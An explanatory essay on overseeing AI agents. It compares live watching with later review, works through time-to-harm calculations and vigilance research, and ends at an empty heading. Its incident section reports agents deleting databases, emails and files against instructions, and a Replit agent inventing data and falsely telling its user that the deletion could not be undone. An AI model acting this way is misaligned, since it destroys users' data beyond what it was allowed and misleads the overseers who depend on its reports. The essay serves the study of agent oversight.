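# Watching AI Agents Live or Reviewing Their Work Afterward

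## The two ways of overseeing an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running code, browsing the web, sending messages or moving money. People can oversee an agent by watching it act and stepping in when something looks wrong, or by letting it finish and then checking what it did. Watching takes up some of the time the agent is meant to save, while a later check may come too late to stop a mistake. Most working arrangements combine the two, with software doing some of the checking.

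### The agent, its actions and its trace

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that there is no consensus on what an agent is. It instead describes features that agents have in common, which are some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) applies much the same test to software agents and excludes tools that only complete a programmer's line of code.

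A chatbot and an agent may run on the same language model, but they differ in what surrounds it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides an agent system into four parts: the model, the software around it (the "harness"), the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates the work.

Suppose the owner of a small shop that sells kitchenware in person and online has given an agent three jobs: answering customer email, issuing refunds and changing the website. The model chooses each action. The harness passes it the incoming email, stores the shop's passwords and determines which tools it can call. The environment is the mailbox, the payment account and the website. The agent acts on authority delegated by the owner. Its actions also affect her customers, who are outside the system and have delegated nothing.

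The harness matters most to an overseer because she can change it in an afternoon. If she removes the tool for sending email but keeps the one for saving drafts, the same model becomes much easier to supervise.

An action is one use of a tool, such as running a search, making an edit or sending a message. Some actions only read information, such as looking up an order. Others write, which means they change something, such as a mailbox, a bank balance or a website. Overseers worry mostly about actions that write, though an agent that reads private data can also leak it.

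The trace is a bulky record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists its contents as the model's reasoning in ordinary language, the tools it selected, the inputs it passed to them, its plans, its exchanges with other software and the content it produced. For a single refund at the shop, the trace might hold the customer's email, the order the agent looked up, a few sentences of reasoning about a broken mug, and a call to the payment tool with an amount. The owner should not trust all of this equally, because the tool call shows what the agent did, while the reasoning is more text from the model, which IMDA warns may not faithfully explain the action.

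### What an overseer is for

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring a system's operation and output, and of intervening when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe.

An overseer's most obvious job is to stop harm. The overseer also corrects errors, most of which aren't harmful, such as a misspelt name or a reply to the wrong question. Good work has to be left alone, and Gaube and colleagues say that good oversight should reduce the risk of people introducing mistakes when they intervene.

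Someone has to answer for what the agent does. If it refunds the wrong customer, the shop owner has to deal with the complaint and cannot pass it on to the software. IMDA's framework keeps humans accountable throughout. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the person who deploys an agent must answer for what it does even when they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions beforehand.

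Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. Someone overseeing an agent needs enough understanding to see when something is wrong, and a working way to intervene.

### During the run or after it

In live supervision, a person watches the agent while it acts and can stop, correct or replace it. In after-the-fact review, a person checks the agent's work once a run is over. A run is one stretch of work, from the instruction to the point where the agent stops.

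Researchers often use the words synchronous and asynchronous for a similar division. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes an asynchronous case at a university. Long after students on a statistics course had read an AI learning assistant's answers, tutors read the logs of these conversations and wrote feedback on at least five of them a week.

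An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow one proposed action before the agent takes it. It falls between live supervision and later review, since the person has to answer when the prompt appears but doesn't have to follow the whole run. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) see a difference in kind between a gate, where nothing happens until somebody approves it, and a switch, where the process continues unless somebody vetoes it. If a customer walks into the shop just as the agent prepares a refund, an approval prompt makes the refund wait, whereas under live supervision it goes through while the owner is at the till.

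An automated check is software, often another AI model, that allows or blocks an agent's actions without asking a person. A person contributes earlier, by writing the rule or choosing the checking model. Baum and Laux call this "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person sets the limits before the system operates and revises them based on what it does.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from tightest to loosest. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent asks at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. At the third, the agent asks only at critical steps or after failures. At the fourth, it never asks, though someone may audit its actions later. These levels are useful, but they don't separate how often the agent asks from whether anyone watches in between. For example, the shop's owner could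 turn off every prompt and still watch the agent work.

### Whether the work has taken effect

A person who reviews an agent's work after a run may be checking output that has not yet affected anyone, or actions that have already taken effect. Many discussions treat these two cases as the same.

Review before release means checking finished work before it takes effect. Programmers do this routinely. A coding agent can propose changes in a separate copy of the program, and the working version stays the same until someone merges them. If a reviewer finds a mistake, they can reject the change before it does any harm. Retrospective review means checking actions that have already taken effect, such as a payment or a delivered email. If a payment was wrong, the reviewer can ask for the money back, apologise, and change the agent's instructions so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

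Baum and Laux classify oversight by whether a person can intervene before an output takes effect, however long that takes. They therefore count a delayed check that still comes before release as a form of real-time oversight, "synchronous with latency", and keep "asynchronous" for review that can only shape what the system does in future. People usually describe both kinds of check as happening "afterwards", which is fine for planning a working day but misleading about what each check can achieve.

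Which check applies depends on how the tools are set up, not just the kind of task. An email can be reviewed before it is sent if the agent can only save drafts, while a website change can only be reviewed afterward if the site publishes every edit immediately. Some setups fall in between. If the site publishes drafts at noon unless someone objects, the owner can veto a change, but any draft the owner is too busy to check that morning is published anyway.

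Holding work back for review has limits, however. Customers who write at nine do not want to wait until six for an answer. A reviewer who looks only at the finished work may also miss things the agent did along the way, such as emailing a supplier to check a price while producing a faultless delivery page. Mitchell and colleagues argue that looking at outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, and that someone must assess its operations while it runs. That seems too strong for a draft web page with a readable trace, but it is hard to dispute for an agent that sends messages and spends money as it works.

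Some actions are hard to undo. IMDA contrasts scheduling a meeting, which an agent can easily reschedule, with emailing someone outside the organisation. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, and for undo functions where technically feasible.

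| Arrangement | When a person looks | If the person does nothing | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | While the agent acts | The agent carries on | Stop, correct or replace it, if quick enough |
| Approval prompt | Before one action | The agent waits | Refuse that action |
| Automated check | Nobody looks at the time | The software allows or blocks the action | Change the rule for next time |
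| Review before release | After the run, before any effect | The work stays unreleased | Reject or fix the work |
| Retrospective review | After the effect | The effect stands | Repair the damage and change the instructions |

### Watching as one job among several

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied supervisory control, in which a person no longer operates a machine by hand but oversees a computer that does. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) derives the term from the way a manager gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Its simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button to reopen the doors.

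One account divides the supervisor's work into five steps: plan the task, instruct the computer, monitor what it does, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) uses "teach" instead of "instruct" and adds a separate step for discovering that the machine has failed or finished.

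At the shop, the owner plans by deciding that the agent may handle refunds but not wholesale contracts, and teaches by writing the returns policy into its instructions. Live supervision covers monitoring and intervening. Retrospective review feeds the learning step, while review before release gives the owner another chance to intervene. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly divide the oversight of coding agents into control set up in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards.

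Baum and colleagues apply Sheridan's list to an agent that sorts, answers and declines email for the head of a research group. They argue that if she reviewed every action as it happened, the agent would no longer save her enough work to be worth having, so she has to supervise it mainly by planning and teaching beforehand and by learning afterwards. This is persuasive for dozens of small messages an hour, but less so for a refund of several hundred dollars, where the possible loss easily justifies a minute of attention.

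### One morning at the shop

At nine the agent starts on the night's email, and it is about to make three mistakes. A customer asks whether a glass lid can go into an oven at 230°C, and the agent drafts a reply saying yes, although the maker's limit is 180°C. Another customer reports a broken $18 mug from a $180 order, and the agent prepares to refund the whole order. The owner has also asked for a new line on the delivery page, and the agent writes that delivery is free above $5, when she meant $50.

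Under live supervision, the owner sits at the screen. She sees the draft about the lid, stops the agent and corrects the figure. When the refund form opens, she takes over and types the right amount, provided she notices the extra zero in the few seconds before the agent submits it. She fixes the delivery page as the agent writes it. By ten o'clock, none of the mistakes has reached a customer, but she hasn't packed any parcels. Nearly everything she watched was correct, which is one reason people find it hard to keep watching.

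Under after-the-fact review, she packs parcels while the agent works and opens the trace at eleven. The delivery page is still a draft because her site publishes nothing until she presses a button, so she changes the 5 to 50 before any customer sees the error. The agent sent the email about the lid just after nine. She sends a correction, which will probably arrive before the customer cooks dinner. How long a mistake takes to cause harm matters as much here as how carefully she reads. The agent has also issued the refund. She can ask the customer to return $162 or write it off, and either way she adds an instruction to refund only the damaged item.

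Neither morning is a sensible daily routine. She might have the agent save its answers about product safety as drafts, ask her before any refund above $50, and leave website changes unpublished until she has read them. Software could block any refund larger than the item's price. The agent could send replies about parcel locations without her approval, and she could read a handful of them at closing time.

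IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that builds automation software, sorted its internal IT requests in much this way. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it before anything happens. Dayos does not give the agent the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

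## Comparing how fast harm happens with how fast it is noticed

Dayos sorted its requests partly by whether anyone could undo a mistake, which often depends on how soon somebody notices it. A shop owner may be able to cancel a wrong refund at ten past nine but not at eleven. She should therefore choose between watching the agent, reviewing its work later and making it wait for approval based partly on how quickly she needs to notice a mistake, which she can estimate.

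### The three times to compare

Time to harm is the time from an action to the point at which nobody can prevent or undo its damage any longer. Time to detect runs from the action to the moment someone notices it was wrong. Time to respond runs from that moment until someone has stopped or undone it. Live supervision can prevent a harm only if

time to detect + time to respond < time to harm

The agent sent the email with the wrong oven temperature just after nine, and the owner found it at eleven, so the time to detect was two hours. If the customer cooks at six in the evening, the time to harm is about nine hours. The owner can write a correction in five minutes, but it has no effect until the customer reads it. She is in time if he checks his email at lunch, but too late if he next checks it after dinner.

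All three times vary from case to case, so planning for a fast harm and a slow response is safer than using averages. If the agent displays its next step before taking it, a watcher may gain a few seconds to spot a mistake before the agent acts.

With periodic review, the time to detect is the wait until the next review plus the time the reviewer then needs to find the error. The time to detect and the time to respond must together be shorter than the time to harm.

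When an action causes harm almost immediately, neither live watching nor later review can prevent the damage. Preventing it requires either a check by a person or software before the action, or a way to delay the harm, such as software that keeps deleted files for two days.

### How long an error waits for a review

If the agent works day and night and its owner reviews the work every T hours, an error is equally likely at any moment between two reviews. The delay between an error and the next review is then T/2 hours on average and T hours at most. With one review a day, the average delay is 12 hours and the longest is 24.

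This is only right if she never misses anything. Let q be her chance of noticing the error at any one review. If that chance is the same each time, she needs 1/q reviews on average to find it. She reaches the first review after T/2 on average, and each further review adds T, so

expected delay = T/2 + (1/q − 1) × T = T × (1/q − 1/2)

If reviews are daily and each has a probability q of catching an error, the expected delay before the error is noticed is 18 hours when q is 0.8 and 36 hours when q is 0.5. The delay has no upper limit, because any review can miss the error. At q = 0.5, three reviews in a row miss one error in eight.

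If each review has a 50% chance of catching the harm (q = 0.5), reviewing twice a day gives an average delay of 18 hours before the harm is noticed. Reviewing once a day with an 80% chance (q = 0.8) gives the same delay. An owner who doubles the number of reviews but rushes each one may therefore not notice harm any sooner.

Real delays are probably longer than the formula gives, because some errors are much harder to see than others. Suppose she has a 90% chance of noticing half of them at each review and a 10% chance of noticing the rest. Her average chance is still 50%, but the expected delay rises from 1.5 review intervals to about five. The formula also applies only if she has a new chance to notice each error at every review. This is true of errors on a web page that stays online, but not of errors in a log entry that she reads once. If she reads only new entries and q is 0.8, she permanently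 misses a fifth of the errors.

The average delay doesn't show how often the reviewer will be in time. To work that out, she can subtract the minutes she needs to find and fix the error from the time to harm, which leaves S. If S is shorter than T, the time between reviews, a review falls within S with probability S/T. If she notices the error with probability q, her chance of preventing the harm is q × S/T.

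### Three mistakes at the shop

The figures here are invented to show the method. Suppose the owner has an 80% chance of noticing an error at each review, and needs ten minutes to find it and five more to fix it. When she watches live, she notices and fixes it within three minutes.

The agent makes three mistakes. It refunds a whole order instead of one mug, and the payment company lets her cancel a refund within an hour. It deletes customer records from a database that has no undo. It also publishes a page offering free delivery on orders above $5 instead of $50, so four customers a day get free delivery they should have paid for, and each one costs the shop $8.

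| | Wrong refund | Deleted records | Misleading web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 1 hour | About 1 second | No single deadline; costs $32 a day |
| Live supervision | In time | Too late | Costs a few cents |
| Review every hour | In time in 60% of cases | Too late | Costs about $1 |
| Review every day | In time in 2.5% of cases | Too late | Costs about $24 |

For the refund, reading takes ten minutes and fixing takes five, which leaves 45 minutes of the hour. An hourly review therefore gets the money back with probability 0.8 × 45/60, or 60%, and a daily review with probability 0.8 × 45/1,440, or 2.5%.

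No review schedule is fast enough for the deleted records. She needs either a check before each deletion or an agent with no deletion tool. If the database kept deleted records for 48 hours, a daily review covering the previous two days would catch about 96% of such mistakes in time.

The loss from the web page grows each day, with no point at which it becomes final. The owner might reasonably settle for a daily review, with an average loss of $24, compared with $168 for a weekly review. She should not accept the same delay if the page gives a wrong oven temperature, because one customer with a shattered lid matters more than several free deliveries.

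### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms faced this problem well before they had language models. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives a detailed timeline.

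In the days before, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still had a function that was no longer in use, and a certain type of order triggered it. The function then kept sending orders to the market without detecting that the customer's original order had already been filled.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Staff generally didn't read messages of this type as they arrived, and nobody acted on them in the 89 minutes before the market opened and the trading that caused the loss began.

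When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, was slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy, and could not halt the orders. Engineers searched for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which triggered the old function there too. They stopped the software after about 45 minutes, by which time 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades.

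Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half before 9:30 to find the fault, but they missed it because they didn't read the messages. After 9:30, someone noticed quickly, and the size of the loss depended on how long the firm took to respond. It lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident or for halting the software when it behaved abnormally. An instruction to stop trading before looking for the cause would probably have saved more money than a better monitoring screen.

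### When agents delete things

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) traces what happened through his posts. On 18 July Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up faults with invented data and reports. He then discovered that it had deleted his database, apparently between two of his working sessions, although he had told it not to change anything without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that the deletion had taken seconds.

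Nobody seems to have been watching the agent, and anyone who was would have had almost no time to react. But the data was still recoverable. The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns an application to an earlier state, could not restore the database, but by 19 July he had found that it could. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

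The time to harm was therefore much longer than Lemkin believed, and the agent's false answer delayed his response. If he had believed the answer and started rebuilding, he might have lost the data needlessly. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer. An overseer needs to know beforehand which actions she can undo and how, because the agent may be wrong about both.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was watching OpenClaw, an open-source agent she had connected to her email, and still couldn't stop it in time. According to her account, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that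 the software had to compress the earlier part of the session to make room, and it lost her instruction in the process.

The agent began deleting emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI failures, records that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini computer it was running on and shut down every process. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but Goldman (2026), writing for Fortune, reports that Yue lost the entire inbox.

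Yue noticed the problem almost immediately, so the outcome depended on how quickly she could respond. She could follow the agent on her phone, but the only control that worked was on another machine. Anyone relying on live supervision should test the stop control from where they will be, on the device they will have with them.

Two months later, an agent destroyed a company's database too quickly for anyone to intervene. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Crane was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database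 and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and there was no confirmation prompt.

PocketOS rented its storage from a company called Railway. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's own explanation. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the decision. The agent instead sent the command directly to Railway's systems, where deletion was immediate and had no undo option. The same action could therefore cause harm after two days or almost immediately, depending on the route. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

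The resulting outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews (2026), and Crane's customers had to manage without the data during that time. Railway also kept separate backups off site, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Most of the response time therefore passed before Crane reached someone who could help.

In October 2026, an AI agent with access to the production server reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television series (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The backup system had failed, so the makers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

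Even a late response can limit the damage when an agent deletes files one after another. In September 2026 a developer reported losing 48,218 files to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that ten earlier jobs had gone well, and that the developer learned of the loss from the agent's message after it had finished. If the deletions ran at an even pace, a person who stopped the agent after 20 seconds would have saved about four fifths of the files.

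Most information about these cases comes from the users' own posts, and reporters tend to pick up sudden, dramatic mistakes and rarely cover slow or invisible ones. The cases show that each of the three times can decide an outcome, but not how often agents cause this kind of harm.

### Harms that the comparison misses

If nobody can recognise an error, q is zero and the expected delay is infinite, however often someone reviews the work. Suppose the shop's agent tells customers that a pan is out of stock when forty are in the storeroom. The customers buy elsewhere without complaining, and the replies in the trace look polite and correct. The owner would find the mistake only by comparing the replies with the stock count. Software teams have the same problem, and Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that agents' coding mistakes can reach live systems unnoticed.

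Other harms are visible, but each instance is too small to attract attention. If the agent refunds $2 too much on each of 30 refunds a week, the shop loses more than $3,000 a year. A reviewer who asks whether each refund was roughly right will approve them all. She is more likely to notice the overpayment if she compares the month's total refunds with the value of the goods that came back.

Some actions cause serious harm only when they add up. Each order from Knight's software was an ordinary purchase or sale of shares, and the danger came from the number of orders. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the software with those entering it. At the shop, the agent might order $900 of stock from each of ten suppliers on a morning when the bank account holds $5,000. Each order could pass an approval prompt, but a limit on the day's total spending would stop the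 sixth, the first one the shop can't pay for.

### How often agents do things that nobody can undo

The best available figure for the share of tool calls that are irreversible comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through its public interface. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

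Irreversible actions are rare, but they can still account for most of the risk. There are 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one. If an agent makes mistakes equally often in both, and an irreversible mistake does 124 times as much harm as a reversible one, the two groups contribute equally to the expected harm. If it does 500 times as much, irreversible mistakes make up 80% of the expected harm. The difference can easily be that large when one mistake means retyping a line and the other means losing the customer records. Anthropic also cautions that a single error among the rare high-risk actions can have significant consequences.

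Agents also make many calls. If each call independently had the average chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one irreversible action. In practice, these actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so some runs will contain several and many will contain none.

Because so few calls are irreversible, checking them beforehand is more practical. If an agent makes 500 calls a day and software can reliably pick out the irreversible ones, its owner would have to approve or reject only about four.

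The shop's owner could face more prompts than that, however. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and jobs with many repeated steps, such as editing files, counted more because the company sampled individual calls rather than whole jobs. If the shop's agent makes nine lookups and drafts for every email it sends, one call in ten is irreversible, more than 12 times the average, and she would face 50 prompts a day.

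Claude also judged each call separately, so it would not have counted a series of harmless-looking actions that added up to something serious. It could not always tell real actions from tests either. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where possible, but reversibility often depends on facts outside the call. For example, Railway's customers could reverse a deletion made on its website but not one that software requested directly, and the Replit agent was wrong about whether its own deletion was reversible. A particular shop would learn more from trying each of its agent's tools on test data, and timing how long its effects can be undone, than from any average.

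## How well people watch automated systems

The calculations so far assume that an owner who watches her agent live notices a mistake within minutes. Since the Second World War, psychologists have tested how well people keep watch, first with radar screens and later with autopilots and self-driving cars. People often miss more the longer they watch, and they can miss far more when they have other work to do. How much more they miss depends heavily on the task.

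### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press review of research on keeping watch.

At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how well people keep watch over time. He sat volunteers in front of a plain clock face with a single hand that moved in regular steps. Now and then the hand jumped two steps at once, and the volunteer had to report it. In results published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments with other tasks,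 at least half of the decline typically came in the first 15 minutes.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical events. Anyone watching a mostly reliable agent needs that ability.

Mackworth also looked for remedies. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. However, the caller also urged people to try harder. The interruption probably helped more than the urging, but their effects can't be separated from a single call.

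Feedback doesn't always work either. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had students watch for a zero among Ds and mirror-image Ds, with about one character flashing each second. In a nine-minute version with 595 students, those who saw an accuracy score after each block held steady from the first block to the last, while the others got clearly worse. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, feedback reduced the decline by more than half. It made no difference in a third experiment, with 281 students at another university. Those students performed better overall, and Robison and colleagues suspect that differences between the groups of students explain the result.

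In practice, the shop owner's watching can also be scored only if somebody knows which mistakes she missed. One way to arrange this is to plant a few known mistakes in a test copy of the shop's system and count how many she catches.

### Failing to see a mistake and failing to report it

If the owner lets a wrong refund through, she may have been unable to tell it from a normal one, or she may have had a slight doubt and decided not to stop the agent. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) briefly introduces the theory.

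In this theory, each refund gives her some evidence that something is wrong. Wrong refunds give more evidence on average than correct ones, but the amounts vary enough that the two overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence at which she stops the agent. Stopping a wrong refund is a hit, and stopping a correct one is a false alarm.

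If the evidence follows a bell curve for both kinds of refund, and c counts upwards from the average for correct refunds, then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − c)  and  false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 1, she catches 84% of wrong refunds and needlessly stops 16% of correct ones. If she raises the criterion to 2, hits fall to 50% and false alarms to 2%. Her eyesight and her knowledge of the shop haven't changed. She just wants more evidence before she acts.

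Other changes could produce the same hit rate.

| What changes | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sensitivity 2, criterion 1) | 84% | 16% |
| She wants more evidence (criterion 2) | 50% | 2% |
| Wrong refunds become harder to distinguish (sensitivity 1) | 50% | 16% |
| She isn't looking two-fifths of the time | 50% | 10% |

The last three rows look the same if you count only the mistakes she caught. Skinner and Giesbrecht criticise much vigilance research for this reason. They add that a loss of sensitivity usually raises false alarms, because normal events also start to look suspicious.

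A stricter criterion may be sensible. Suppose the agent takes 500 actions a day and five are wrong. With the criterion at 1, the owner catches about four of the five and makes 79 needless stops. With the criterion at 2, she catches two or three and makes 11 needless stops. The stricter criterion therefore avoids about 39 needless stops for each extra mistake she lets through. That is worthwhile for misspelt names but not for oven temperatures, so she should use a different criterion for each.

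### Why people miss more as time passes

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about what changes in people during a long watch. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people become less willing to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a different clock task, found that people become less able to see one. Two other psychologists also suggested that year that watchers sometimes stop attending to the display altogether.

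For a while the evidence seemed to favour a loss of sensitivity, at least in some tasks. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis of 42 studies that found such a loss in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. But in many of these experiments people made hardly any false alarms, even at the start. If a person who makes almost no false alarms becomes stricter, her hits fall but her false alarms can hardly fall any further. The standard formulas then show a loss of sensitivity that may not have happened.

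In a 2016 experiment, Thomson, Besner and Smilek asked people to watch for names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, the stream also included some names of animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers compared only responses to these two kinds of animal, they found that people became more reluctant to report a match over time but no worse at telling the two kinds apart. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that the experiment was not suited to measuring either change. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and his colleagues ignored large parts of the literature.

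A newer method avoids some of these problems by varying how obvious the signal is. If someone becomes less able to see signals, she confuses similar cases more often. If she becomes stricter, she needs a stronger signal before she reports it. If she stops looking, she misses even the most obvious signals, which neither of the other changes would explain.

With this method, McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found all three changes in 99 young adults. In a later, larger study, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) tested 356 people with a fast pace and a noisy display, chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. People adopted a stricter criterion and their attention lapsed more often, but the researchers found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. A reanalysis of an earlier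 study suggested that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from a badly specified model. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also attribute the decline to a stricter criterion.

The recent evidence therefore favours reluctance and inattention as explanations for the decline. Klein and Feltmate still would not rule out a loss of sensitivity in some tasks, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for it.

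What an overseer should do depends on why she is missing mistakes. If she can no longer tell good refunds from bad ones, she needs a clearer display, such as one that puts the refund next to the price of the damaged item. If she has become too reluctant to step in, she needs a less disruptive way to stop the agent, such as a pause button that lets it resume where it left off. Training with frequent mistakes also helps, since people who train with frequent signals detect more of them when they later become rare than people who train with few. If she has stopped looking, she needs a break, a shorter watch or someone to take over.

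She can find out which problem she has by including an absurd mistake among the planted ones, such as an $18,000 refund for a mug, since she would miss it only if she wasn't looking.

### Watching while doing other work

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who mostly had nothing else to do, the shop owner has parcels to pack. This creates a different problem, automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too rarely because it has been reliable and other work competes for attention.

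Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main condition, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some volunteers, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

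When people had other tasks besides monitoring, they caught 33% of the automated system's failures if its reliability was constant and 82% if it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied.

The constant condition included people whose system was consistently poor, and unreliability alone was not enough to keep them checking. So the explanation can't just be that good automation lulled people. More plausibly, people in this condition settled on how much attention the system deserved and gave the rest to steering and fuel. People whose system varied in reliability had a reason to keep reconsidering.

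Failures in this experiment were also fairly frequent. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once. People were less likely to catch the failure late in the session than early on. A single failure is closer to what someone faces when their agent has worked well all month, but it means each volunteer was tested only once.

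Experience may not help much. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and found complacency among experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. This bias affected teams as well as individuals, so adding a second overseer who sees the same explanation from the agent may give less protection than expected.

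Some of what researchers call complacency is reasonable. If an agent has made one small mistake in a month, its owner would waste time by checking every action. But if the next mistake could be serious, checking only rarely is unwise.

### People can sometimes watch well

People can sometimes monitor automation well. The volunteers in the 1993 experiment did so very well when they had no other task. In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone tested people on a simulated air traffic control display, with and without a computer aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed once early and once late in the session. People with the aid detected conflicts about as well as people without it, and so showed no sign of complacency. These volunteers also had only one display to watch, which may explain why the result differs from those of Parasuraman and colleagues.

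The National Academies Press review describes experiments in which people monitored six to 36 sources of signals for several hours with little or no decline in performance. They still missed a fair number of signals, so steady performance is not necessarily good. In another experiment, the performance of people watching three displays at once began to decline from the first signal.

People are better at watching when signals are strong and stay visible longer, when they know where to look, and when fewer irrelevant events go by. An agent's owner controls some of these conditions. If her screen shows only payments and outgoing messages, not the hundreds of searches in between, she has fewer events to look at and each is more likely to matter.

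### Watching a car drive

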